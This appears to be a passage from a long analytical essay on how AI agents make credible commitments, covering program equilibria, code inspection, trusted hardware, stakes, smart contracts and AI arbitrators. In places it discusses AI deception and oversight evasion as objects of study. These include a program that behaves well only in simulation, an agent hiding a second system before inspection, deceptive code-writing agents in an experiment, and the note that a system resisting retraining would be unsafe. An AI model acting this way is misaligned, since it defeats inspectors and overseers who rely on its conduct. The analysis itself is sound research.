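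Demski and colleagues object for a different reason: a single calculation chooses the whole policy, so no agent-moment has to decide whether to trust another. They consider this unrealistic because a capable agent will need to do new thinking when it meets a new situation. In their view, a useful result should allow for an earlier agent-moment that cannot predict what a later one will do and has to trust it on more general grounds, a requirement they call the Vingean Principle.

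### Agents that distrust themselves

Their second theorem concerns Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent considers one action at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

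If the agent thinks its other choice will be green with probability g, pressing green is worth $10g and pressing red is worth $5(1 − g), so red is better whenever g is below 1/3. Pressing red both times is therefore a self-distrusting equilibrium. Each agent-moment would like the $10, but it correctly predicts that the other will press red, so it presses red too.

This agent has a strong reason to modify itself, because it would get $10 instead of $5 if it could press green the first time and force itself to press green the second time. To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues assume Policy Coordination, the condition that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each action it prescribes, judged separately, is at least as good as the action the agent actually takes. The button-presser violates this condition, because pressing green both times is better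 overall but each press looks worse by itself.

If both assumptions hold, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it strictly preferred one after some observation. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of its policy is just as good overall. Policy Coordination then implies that each action in that version is at least as good as the action the agent takes. The effective version contains only ordinary actions, so some ordinary action is at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the supposed preference.

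Demski and colleagues object that the result relies too heavily on the coordination assumption. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't distrust itself, so it doesn't explain how an agent could come to trust its later choices.

Self-distrust can also break an agreement that every agent-moment wants to keep. Suppose an AI system will receive 100 units if it makes two payments of 20, and nothing if it misses either. Two copies of the system are each responsible for one payment, and neither can see what the other does. Both want the system to end up with as much as possible, but a copy will keep its 20 units if it thinks the other has less than a 20% chance of paying. If both are this pessimistic, neither pays, so both predictions prove correct and the other party to the agreement gets nothing.

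Even an agent with a perfect memory could fall into a pattern like this. Suppose it can take 0, 1 or 2 units in every round, has a discount factor of 0.9, and expects all its later selves to take 0 forever if it ever takes anything but 1. Taking 1 in every round is worth 10, while taking 2 now and getting 0 afterwards is worth only 2. No agent-moment therefore departs from the pattern, although taking 2 in every round would be worth 20. This trap is more fragile, because it depends on a threat that fails Selten's test. After a departure, the next agent-moment would gain by taking 2, since it expects nothing from later rounds whatever it does.

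The third theorem in *Understanding Trust* comes closer to explaining self-trust. The agent knows that its later choices will follow the same decision procedure, but not what those choices will be. In exchange, the theorem requires that each self-modification change the response to only one observation and not force further self-modification. The agent must also be able to estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it had already found that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

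All three theorems assume that self-modification works exactly as intended. Demski's *understanding trust project update* describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning. He considers it an incremental improvement.

### What the theorems offer a bargaining partner

Policy Fairness is hardest to defend when another party is deciding whether to sign. Suppose that party can recognise a real lock but not an honest character, so it signs only if it sees a real lock. An agent that would share anyway then gets 3.70 with the lock and 2 without it, although its effective policy is the same in both cases, so it strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem therefore excludes the kind of partner for whom a commitment device is useful, one who trusts a visible mechanism more than a disposition it can't see.

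The kind of trust used in the theorems is also too much to ask of a partner. In this sense, an agent trusts its later self if it has no wish to change it. The loser of the race would modify the winner to hand over all 10,000 units, so it doesn't trust even a winner that is certain to hand over the agreed 5,000. The loser only needs to be able to rely on the winner for the agreed share, which two parties with different goals can reasonably hope for.

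The proofs compare policies using one utility function and one prior throughout. Demski expects this work to apply mainly to AI systems trusting other AI systems when their values are, in a strong sense, "pinned down". It does not cover cases where a developer changes those values from outside. A partner who doubts that the agent meets the assumptions also has no reason to accept the conclusion.

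Even the fixed prior is a problem for a real agent, because the agent's earliest beliefs may be almost arbitrary. Demski and colleagues suggest that an updateless agent should take new evidence into account whenever its predictor does. Their example is a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and refuse to pay if the estimated chance of the losing side is above 10/11. If Omega instead averages over every series of tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay.

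This partly answers which beliefs the agent should use to judge the pact. If the other side based its decision to sign on a prediction of what the agent would do given the forecasts available that day, the agent should judge the pact by those forecasts and ignore later ones. But Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to extend the idea to beliefs that change through further reasoning.

Demski has since moved closer to the partner's question. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and is instead modelling when one reasoner with limited computing power should trust another. One reasoner represents human progress and the other AI progress.

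### A promise inherited by a retrained system

Suppose version 1 of an AI system buys parts for a company. It promises a supplier 100 units next year if the supplier spends 60 on equipment now. Version 1 would certainly pay, and the supplier knows this. But there is an 80% chance that the developer will retrain the system before then, and the supplier gives a retrained version only a 30% chance of paying. The promise is worth

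0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 44

to the supplier, so it refuses. It would accept only if it thought a retrained version had at least a 50% chance of paying. Version 1's honesty is not enough to save the deal.

If the developer does retrain the system, it is unclear who is bound by the promise, because version 1 no longer runs and version 2 did not make it. If version 2 has the same prior, goals and updateless decision rule, it will treat the promise as version 1 would have. If retraining has changed any of these, version 2 may not treat the promise as its own. The company is the most natural party to hold responsible, because it benefits from the parts whichever version it uses. But if the company leaves payments to the system and nobody can make the company pay, the supplier still depends on version 2. Version 1's good record is of limited help because, as *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong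 and Van Kleek, 2026) argues, language-model agents lack the grounding that reputation mechanisms need.

Version 2 can keep the promise only if it has a record of the terms, access to the money, and a reason to pay. The record is the easiest to pass on, and the supplier can keep its own copy. The reason could be a goal, a decision rule, or a penalty that also deters version 2.

Version 2 must also pass the obligation to its own successors. If each retrained version has a 90% chance of preserving it, the obligation has a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of surviving five rounds of retraining, just below the 60% the supplier needs. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the same problem for corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction from its operators. A corrigible system is of little use if it replaces itself with one that is not, so the paper proposes penalising an agent for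 creating successors that lack the property or would fail to pass it on. A similar penalty could protect promises, but someone would have to specify which actions create a successor. The paper assumes a known list of such actions and leaves the general definition open.

Checking version 2 of an agent does not establish how version 3 will behave. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves a related result about agents that rewrite the software around a fixed language model. Two processes can start with the same agent, pass the same tests and produce the same first successor, yet the next update improves the agent in one process while no later update helps in the other. The proof concerns improvement rather than promises and allows unrestricted updates, but it still gives the supplier a reason to ask for a new check after every update. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement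 in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that guarantees about an update mechanism need rechecking when the mechanism changes, and cites evidence that alignment-related results can shift over a short series of updates.

Version 1 is poorly placed to check version 2, since it may no longer be running and cannot predict everything a more capable successor will do. The developer can give both versions the same test cases, including simulated debts, but it may have little reason to look for a problem that costs only the supplier money. For agents built to bargain on someone's behalf, Leskelä suggests letting the other party observe the details of their training. The supplier could then see whether the developer had rewarded version 2 for avoiding payment, even if it couldn't interpret the finished system.

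The developer's own promise matters most because a system that accepts every correction from its developer cannot guarantee anything that the developer might train away. A system that resisted retraining to keep its promises would be unsafe for everyone else. The supplier therefore needs the developer to agree to test whether each new version will keep outstanding promises before it replaces the old one, and to pay the 100 units itself if the new version won't pay.

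## Commitments that other agents can inspect

The supplier had to rely on the developer because it couldn't tell what version 2 would do. The loser of the race for power has the same difficulty with the winner. If each party could read the procedure the other will use to decide, it wouldn't have to take the other's word and could make its own promise depend on what it read.

### Programs that read each other

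In a program game, each player submits a computer program that takes the other programs' source code as input and chooses an action for the player. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player could do better by submitting a different program. According to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011), Howard introduced the idea in 1988 and Tennenholtz developed it formally in 2004.

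In the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submitted any other program would face a program that defects, and so would get at most 1.

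Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. It doesn't require patience or future dealings, because if either player submits a program that defects, the other player's program will read it and respond.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games much like the one for repeated games. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gave an example of how lopsided the results can be. One player's program cooperates 60% of the time and the other's always cooperates, but each program defects if the other player submits a different program. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 and the second 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The second player prefers this to the 1 it would get by submitting a different program. As in repeated games, the players still have to bargain over which equilibrium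 to choose.

Requiring an exact copy also makes cooperation fragile. If one player adds a space or a comment, the programs no longer match and both defect. They also defect if one player reorders the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", although its meaning is unchanged. Two governments signing a formal pact could agree on the exact text, but developers who wrote their systems years apart are unlikely to have produced matching code.

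### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. The obvious way to do this is to run the other program and copy its action, but if both programs do this, they run each other in an endless loop and neither finishes.

In 2014, Barasz and others proposed a program, FairBot, that searches for a proof instead. FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Two FairBots might seem likely to get stuck as well, since each needs a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, which stopped proof-based agents from trusting their successors, here guarantees that they cooperate:

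1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If the axioms prove P, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates. Each will then cooperate, so P will be true.
3. The axioms are strong enough to prove this themselves, so they prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, they therefore prove P.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

This argument puts no limit on how long the search may take. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) showed that a version of it works for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. Two such FairBots cooperate if their limits are large enough, and Oesterheld notes that the limits needn't be the same.

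FairBot still cooperates with a copy of itself that has extra spaces or comments, and as long as its axioms prove only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But its programmer has to choose carefully which statement it tries to prove. A program that searches for a proof that the other program will defect, and defects if it finds one, will defect against its own copy by the same argument.

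FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 5 instead of 3. A variant called PrudentBot avoids this by also checking how the other program would treat one that always defects. That check requires an extra axiom stating that the original axioms are consistent. Filan points out that extra checks have a drawback, because the more complicated a program is, the harder it is for other programs to prove anything good about it.

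### Cooperation by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) introduces a simple way for a program to simulate another program without an endless loop. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies the result.

When two copies meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Eventually one of the programs cooperates without running a simulation. Every program earlier in the chain copies that action, so both players cooperate and each get 3. Since each program ends the chain with probability ε, the chain contains 1/ε programs on average, or 10 if ε is 0.1 and 100 if it is 0.01.

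An opponent that always defects gets 5 when Oesterheld's program cooperates without looking, and 1 when it simulates the opponent and copies the defection. Its expected payoff is

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε,

which is no more than 3 if ε is at most 0.5.

The program closely resembles tit for tat in a repeated game with discount factor δ = 1 − ε. Each simulation corresponds to a round, and cooperating without simulating corresponds to tit for tat's opening move. A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, for a discounted average of 5(1 − δ) + δ. Substituting 1 − ε for δ gives 1 + 4ε again. The limit of 0.5 on ε therefore matches the threshold of 0.5 on δ, above which constant defection scores less than cooperation.

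An opponent can sometimes do better by randomizing between cooperation and defection. If ε is 0.5 and the opponent cooperates half the time, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The opponent then expects 3.125, slightly more than it would get by always cooperating. No amount of randomizing beats always cooperating if ε is at most 1/3, and a much smaller ε gives a safe margin but takes more computation. Similarly, in the repeated game, a player can exploit an impatient tit-for-tat partner by alternating between defection and cooperation unless δ is at least 2/3.

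Programs that use different methods can also cooperate. Suppose one player submits Oesterheld's program and the other submits a program that cooperates if it can prove "if this program cooperates, the other will too". The proof is easy, because Oesterheld's program always cooperates with a program that cooperates. The players therefore don't have to agree in advance on a method or on the exact text of their programs.

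### Outcomes that simulation can and cannot reach

Oesterheld's original program works badly with more than two players. If it simulates two others, and each simulated program does the same, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is 0.1, that is 1.8, so the simulations multiply faster than they end. The program also uses only the other player's last action, so it can't reproduce the Grim Strategy, which responds to any past defection.

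In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) removed both limits by changing how the programs use random numbers. Each program receives a list of random numbers as input and reads down it to the first number below ε. The position of this number determines how many earlier rounds the program simulates.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.6, 0.3, 0.05. Two numbers come before 0.05, so the program simulates two earlier rounds. For the first, it runs every program, including itself, on a list that starts at 0.05, and each makes its opening move. For the second, it runs them on a list that starts at 0.3, so they act as if one round had already happened. Because all the simulated programs receive the same list, they all stop at the same point.

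The difference matters when the players have to know whom to punish. In one of the paper's examples, the second and third players can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 units, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. The first player can leave these payoffs alone or move 3 units between the other two. If both cooperate, each of the three players gets 6. If only the second player defects, it gets 3 + 8 = 11. To deter this, the first player has to move 3 units from the second player to the third, and the third has to defect as well, which leaves the second player with 8 − 3 = 5.

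If the first player's program simulated only one of the other players, chosen at random, it might detect a defection by the second player but not the reason for it. The second player might have defected first, or it might be punishing the third. The new programs simulate the whole history, so they can identify who defected first.

If all the programs can read the same list of random numbers, they can reach any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without a shared list, each program has to simulate the others using its own random numbers, so the actions it simulates may differ from the ones the others actually take. Cooperation is still an equilibrium in the three-player example. But Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other can't reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's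 theorem, and they leave open which ones such programs can reach. Parties to a large bargain could probably avoid this problem by agreeing on a public source of random numbers.

### Disclosing information on conditions

A conditional commitment binds a party to act in a certain way if the others have bound themselves too. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this idea to private information. In an example from the paper, two countries are on the verge of war over territory, and only the second country knows whether its army is strong. If it admitted inspectors to prove its strength, the inspectors would also learn which of two places was its weak point.

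Suppose the first country would gain 2 units by attacking the weak point and lose 3 by attacking the wrong place. Without an inspection, it would have an even chance of guessing correctly and an expected payoff of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so it wouldn't attack. An inspection would reveal the weak point, so it would attack and gain 2. A strong second country may therefore refuse to admit inspectors. If the first country then thinks its rival is probably weak, it will offer too little, and the two will fight.

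With a conditional commitment, the second country reveals its information only if the first has bound itself to accept the agreed division and not to launch a surprise attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments make possible every efficient outcome in which each party expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it while withholding their own information. They also extend Oesterheld's simulation method to show how programs could implement these commitments.

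The paper presents this as an upper limit on what advanced systems might achieve and says that current systems don't have these abilities. Conditional disclosure could prevent wars caused by private information, but not wars caused by a foreseen shift in power.

### Programs that have to last

In a one-shot program game, the programs' outputs determine the outcome. When agents bargain about the future, time passes between submitting a program and carrying out the promise, and the program has to govern every round in between.

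Suppose the two agents who divide 100 units in each of two rounds submit programs that accept 55 and 45 in both rounds as long as the other program does the same. If these programs make the decisions in both rounds, it doesn't matter that the first agent's outside option later rises to 60, because its program still accepts 55. The second agent can therefore safely spend its 60 units on preparations and net 30.

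If the first agent can replace its program between rounds, the new one will demand 75 and the second agent will net only 10. If the second agent thinks this will happen with probability r, it expects to net 30 − 20r. Its outside options are worth 20, so it should go ahead only if r is at most 50%.

A program could include a rule against replacing it without the other party's consent, or a rule that any replacement must contain the same promise. An inspector would then have to read the update procedure as well as the rule for dividing the units. The promise could fail in any round in which somebody could replace the program, even if no units are due.

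The pact to share power is most at risk after the race, when the winner will control the computers that run its program and would gain 5,000 units by switching the program off. The other side can inspect the program repeatedly during the race, but inspections protect that side only while it can still respond.

The other side could also test the program by simulating a future in which the program has won. In the program games that Cooper and colleagues study, simulated programs can't tell that they are in a simulation, because the real programs receive the same kind of input. But a real winner would see a lot of evidence of its victory, much of which might be hard to fake. A program that shares when simulated could therefore still keep everything after a real victory.

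### What inspection requires

Inspection can support a promise only if others can read the code, the code they read is the code that runs, and nobody changes it before the promise falls due. Suppose a supplier needs at least a 60% chance of payment to accept a deal, and expects no payment if any of these requirements fails. If it is 80% confident that each requirement holds and treats them as independent, its overall confidence is only 0.8³ ≈ 51%, so it should refuse. At 85% for each, its overall confidence is about 61%, just enough to accept.

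Ordinary source code is often readable, but Rice's theorem in computer science implies that no general procedure can determine how every possible program will behave. Programmers can still write particular programs that are easy to check, but neural networks are much harder to check. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network's weights are an enormous, unstructured set of numbers, and that different sets can produce the same behaviour. Feeding one network's weights into another would take an extremely large amount of computation and give the second network little useful information.

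Leskelä illustrates the difficulty with a small worm whose nervous system has 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped the connections between them, but after years of effort they still mostly can't explain how the system works. Dividing an AI system into simpler modules might not help much, because it could use a trustworthy-looking module deceptively. Even an inspector that understood how a system reasons in general might not be able to predict what the system would do in a particular bargain.

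Leskelä also suggests that capable systems might eventually redesign themselves to be more compact and easier to read. Commitments would then be weak at first and stronger later. That timing would be bad for a bargain over an intelligence explosion, since the parties would need to make it before the redesign.

The other party can simulate a network instead of reading it, but must have some way to run the network. Giving that party a copy would also give it the system's abilities. Even when code is readable, inspection can hurt the program's owner, because code that includes the lowest share the program will accept reveals the owner's bargaining position.

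Checking which code is running is more practical. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that isolate a program even from the machine's owner. These environments can give outsiders cryptographic proof of which program is running, including a digital fingerprint of a model's weights. On recent NVIDIA chips, this protection slows language models by no more than 7%. But researchers have found ways to extract secrets from them, for example by measuring how long the processor takes to retrieve data. If an attack revealed the key used to sign the proofs, the machine's owner could forge them.

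Even a genuine proof establishes only which model is running, not that the model will keep a promise or that it controls the resources. A company could run the promised system in protected hardware while another system decided whether to pay the supplier. The supplier would need an arrangement in which only the inspected program could release money from the account, much as a blockchain contract controls the funds it holds.

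Schlegel and Sun also point out that someone may modify a program after the inspection. Regular proofs would reveal the change but couldn't reverse it. The supplier could stop work if it found out before spending its 60 units, but a later warning would be of little use.

An agent could meet all three requirements and still escape its promise in the way Leskelä warned of, by arranging its surroundings before the inspection. For example, one side in the race could build a second system to seize the winnings, then submit an honest program for inspection. The honest program would try to hand over 5,000 units, but the second system would already have taken them.

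An inspector could ask about everything the agent had started, but Leskelä considers it impossibly strict to require that agents hide no relevant information about their surroundings. A more capable agent would also find hiding places the inspector had not thought of. Inspection is therefore least reliable when a rising party has to convince a declining one. Yet it would be more useful there than between equals, because equals can still retaliate against each other.

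### Language models that read each other's programs

A developer could avoid some of these problems by having a neural network write an ordinary program and letting that program act. Other agents could then inspect readable code, and language models could do much of the reading. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models can read such programs accurately and what code they write when others will read it.

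The reading test used 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each one, a model had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. In one version of the test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed the comments and replaced the class names, which often describe the strategy. In another, they replaced all the names with meaningless strings. The models predicted correctly this often:

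| Model | Original code | Class names replaced | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The better models evidently followed the logic of the code and didn't just rely on descriptive names, which an author can easily make misleading. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for a particular word. As he remembered it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

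An accuracy of 88% is still low for a high-stakes bargain, since the model misjudges about one program in eight. Always giving the more common answer would also be right at least half the time. The models were less accurate on programs that make random choices, as Oesterheld's does. Newer, much stronger models may do better. But the test covers only ten rounds against a harmless partner, so a program could pass it and still contain an instruction to defect in round 11, or once its owner has become strong enough.

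In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds. Each agent could then study the opponent's last program and write a new one, for ten cycles. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it would help. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can take each other's coins.

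The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Cooperative agents had moderate losses against the other two types. In a simulation where the more successful types became more common, the purely payoff-maximising agents took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could become established. Readable code therefore did not reliably favour honest agents.

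The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first cycle and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs similar to tit for tat, which respond to what the opponent has done and don't need to read its code. The cooperation in this experiment may therefore be due more to repetition than to inspection. A one-shot game would have been a better test of program equilibrium, because a program in such a game can respond only to its opponent's code.

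Lin and colleagues used language models to repeatedly improve one agent's program in response to the other agents' code. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a game where agents gather food together. These results show that models can use each other's code to work together. But the agents in these games mostly benefit from the same outcome, so they have little reason to break an agreement.

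Both studies also gave agents their opponents' actual code, so neither tested whether an agent could detect a false copy. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, agents could write a new program after every ten rounds, so their code committed them only for the current ten rounds.

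## Enforcement by third parties and pledged assets

A commitment can remain binding after an agent's program changes only if someone else can penalize the agent for a breach. A court can do this by seizing property, and a neutral holder can do it by keeping a deposit.

### How a stake changes the condition

Without an enforcer, an agreement holds only if g ≤ δL, where g is what a party gains in the current round by breaking it and L is what the breach costs it from the next round on. If the party also forfeits a stake S as soon as it breaks the agreement, the condition becomes

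g ≤ δL + S.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threat of permanent defection is enough only if δ is at least 0.5. Suppose δ is 0.3. A player who defects gains 5 − 3 = 2 now and loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round. Those later losses are worth only

0.3 × 2/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.86

today. The stake has to cover the difference, so each player must pledge at least 2 − 0.86 = 1.14. As long as both cooperate, neither loses the stake, and it can secure every later round too.

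A fine works the same way if the player has something the court can take. But the enforcer has to be reliable and fast. If it collects after only half of breaches, the stake must double to about 2.29. If it always collects, but a round late, the player gives the loss a weight of only 0.3, and the stake must be about 3.81. Slow courts are therefore least effective against impatient parties, who are also least restrained by the prospect of future dealings.

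The recipient of a forfeited stake also matters. If the holder would destroy the stake, both players would rather split it after a breach, and a player who expects this has less to fear from breaking the agreement. If the stake goes to the injured player, that player won't want to cancel the penalty but may gain by falsely claiming a breach. Someone then has to judge the accusation as well as hold the stake.

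### Prizes larger than anything the parties own

In Forethought's example of the race for power, each side controls 10 units when it signs the pact, and the winner will control 10,000. The winner gains 5,000 units by breaking the pact, so deterring it would take a pledge of at least 5,000, or 500 times what it owns at signing. Even if it had pledged everything it owned at that point, it could forfeit all 10 units and still have 9,990.

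The two sides could add to their stakes as they grow. Suppose a neutral holder has 75% of each side's resources at the start of a round, and each side must give the other 50% of its resources at the end. If one side grows from 100 units to 150, it ends up with 75 if it keeps the agreement, and with 150 − 75 = 75 if it breaks the agreement and forfeits its stake. Any faster growth would make a breach worthwhile. Even a side that had pledged all its resources could be trusted only until they doubled, so this method fails if a sudden breakthrough more than doubles a side's resources within a round.

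### Courts, escrow and future income

Private parties can usually rely on a contract and a court. They can also use escrow, in which a neutral holder keeps an asset until the terms of the deal determine who gets it. But escrow can't hold wealth that nobody has yet. Forethought argues that how much this limit matters depends on how people will acquire the new resources.

If governments auction future resources, people can buy them with present wealth. Two people who agree about everything but want to trade across outcomes can each put $1,000 in escrow, and whoever receives the $2,000 can bid for about twice as much as either could have alone. Radio spectrum is a precedent. Nobody could own it in the early twentieth century, and people treated the first serious proposal to auction it as a joke, but the first American auction raised more than $600 million.

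If a government instead gives every citizen an equal claim to the new resources, savings from before the windfall may be too small to secure a promise. Suppose Bob has 3 units today and promises Annie 30 of the 100 he will have if resources turn out to be plentiful. He would rather forfeit the 3 than hand over 30, so Annie needs a claim on his future income.

Annie may not be able to enforce her deal with Bob in court. In most common-law jurisdictions, people generally can't assign income they expect from a contract that doesn't yet exist. The law also restricts signing away guaranteed future income, to protect people from their own bad decisions. Forethought concludes that today's common-law courts would not recognise a deal made while it is still uncertain whether anyone will receive the rights being traded. A private arbitrator could rule in Annie's favour, but might have no way to make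 Bob pay.

The new resources might also stay under public control, with no private owners. People could then trade only their influence over how the public uses them. Most democracies ban selling votes. Swapping votes is effectively legal in the United States, but the secret ballot makes it hard to check that the other voter kept the bargain.

No higher court can force states to pay what they owe, and even private contracts depend on courts surviving until payment is due. A contract about the world after an intelligence explosion can be enforced only if the legal system still works then and is still more powerful than the party that owes the money.

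### Institutions that bind a ruler

Courts have particular trouble enforcing a contract against a ruler who controls them. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied how seventeenth-century England dealt with this problem. The Stuart kings forced wealthy subjects to lend them money and often failed to repay on the agreed terms. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, judges became more independent, and Parliament had shown that it could replace a king who overstepped his powers.

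The government's debt then rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government wanted the money for a war with France, and North and Weingast argue that people were willing to lend it because the new institutions made the promise to repay credible. The Crown gained access to credit by giving up the power to default at will, much as the first agent in the original example gained 30 units by putting 25 at risk.

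Parliament could have defaulted too, but it represented many of the propertied people whom a default would have hurt. The arrangement also depended on the Crown's need for taxes that only Parliament could grant. A ruler whose AI systems could produce its revenue and fight its wars would need anyone else's consent much less. Such institutions may therefore restrain a party during the race for power but not after it has won.

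### Contracts executed by cryptographic networks

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep so that no single owner can change it. The parties deposit funds, and the program distributes the money according to its rules, without a judge. The contracts in the CoopEval experiment worked similarly.

Operators of real networks have their own interests, and *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how they can exploit their position. A block producer, the operator who decides which transactions enter the record and in what order, can see other agents' moves and insert its own just before or after them.

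An auctioneer can do something similar in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are 100 and 70, the winner should pay 70. But if the auctioneer can read the bids and add a false one of 99, the winner pays 29 too much, even though the program has followed its rules exactly.

The intermediary may also take bribes. Agents that don't want to reveal their own code might ask a mediator to vouch for it, and one of them could pay the mediator to lie. Sun and colleagues point out that the mediator can sometimes do this without risk, because no single agent has the evidence to expose it. Agents can also give the contract false information. A program can release 100 units to a supplier when it receives a report that the parts have arrived, but someone has to check that the report is true.

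Networks have two main ways to show that they ran a program correctly. They can attach a cryptographic proof to each result, but in 2023 this made even small neural networks 10 to 20 times slower to run. Most networks therefore rely on monitoring and penalties, so the stake must again be large enough to deter cheating. An operator that would forfeit $1 million has no reason to pass up a chance to steal $20 million. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties fall short when payoffs are occasionally extreme, and cite a loss of about $20 million in which someone exploited the gap between penalty and payoff.

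A reliably enforced contract can still be unfair. Sun and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which an agent learned to propose contracts that gave it almost all the surplus. They expect agents to compete for this position, for example by flooding the network to block other agents' commitments.

### AI arbitrators

Some disputes, such as whether a moral theory has turned out to be correct, need judgement that a simple program can't provide. Ava and Ben could appoint an AI model as their arbiter, which might first have to pass agreed tests of fairness and rigour. It could rule for either of them or cancel the deal. Forethought thinks such a model could have advantages over a human arbiter, including a record of answering many similar questions fairly and biases that are easier to audit. Ava and Ben would still have to bargain over which model to use and how to word the question, since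 each choice could favour one of them.

Leskelä proposes an arbitrator that would tell each party whether the others mean to keep their commitments. It would have vastly more computing power than any of them and would punish nobody, so agents that would never accept a common ruler might accept it. But the example of the worm with 302 neurons suggests that being much more capable than another agent may not be enough to read its mind. Leskelä expects the arbitrator to rely partly on an agent's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

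Such an arbitrator adds nothing to S. It helps an honest party prove its honesty without giving a dishonest one a reason to pay.

The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as the agents improved, and the agents would have to pay for it out of the surplus. In Forethought's race, the two sides could pay for an arbitrator that cost 1,000 units when their odds were even, but not once one side had a 99% chance of winning, because the surplus had shrunk to 879 units. Leskelä suggests that the parties might need an arbitrator only during an unstable early period, until they had made most of the valuable commitments.

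The two sides can instead use an intermediary they both already trust, which takes fewer resources. If A and C can't read each other but both can read B, B can vouch for each to the other. Longer chains are less reliable. If each link is right 80% of the time and the links fail independently, two links are both right only 64% of the time.

### Who controls the enforcer

Verification isn't enough if the winner would gain by breaking its word openly. Forethought therefore considers an enforcer that the parties build together, such as an impartial US-Chinese military force controlled by AI systems that are required to uphold the two countries' pact.

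The danger is that one side will capture the enforcer, since any enforcer strong enough to protect the victim is also strong enough to help whoever captures it. Suppose two powers have 10 divisions each, and an enforcer with three joins whichever side is attacked. An attacker then has 10 divisions against 13, but if it takes over the enforcer first, it has 13 against 10.

Forethought accepts that the risk of capture has made a world police force unworkable in the past, but argues that capture could matter far less if AI systems controlled the force, because both sides would design those systems and could, in principle, make their motives tamper-proof and easy to verify. Leskelä likewise argues that if several agents of similar ability build the arbitrator together, each can be fairly confident that none of the others has secretly biased it.

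Both replies assume that the builders can understand what they are building. Joint construction helps because each side can watch the training and inspect the result, but present methods may still produce a system whose motives neither side understands. Leskelä's reply also requires the builders to be roughly equal. Once one side is well ahead, it may be able to hide a flaw that the other can't find. The two sides would therefore have to build the enforcer early, and Forethought concedes that the technology would be relatively untested at that point.

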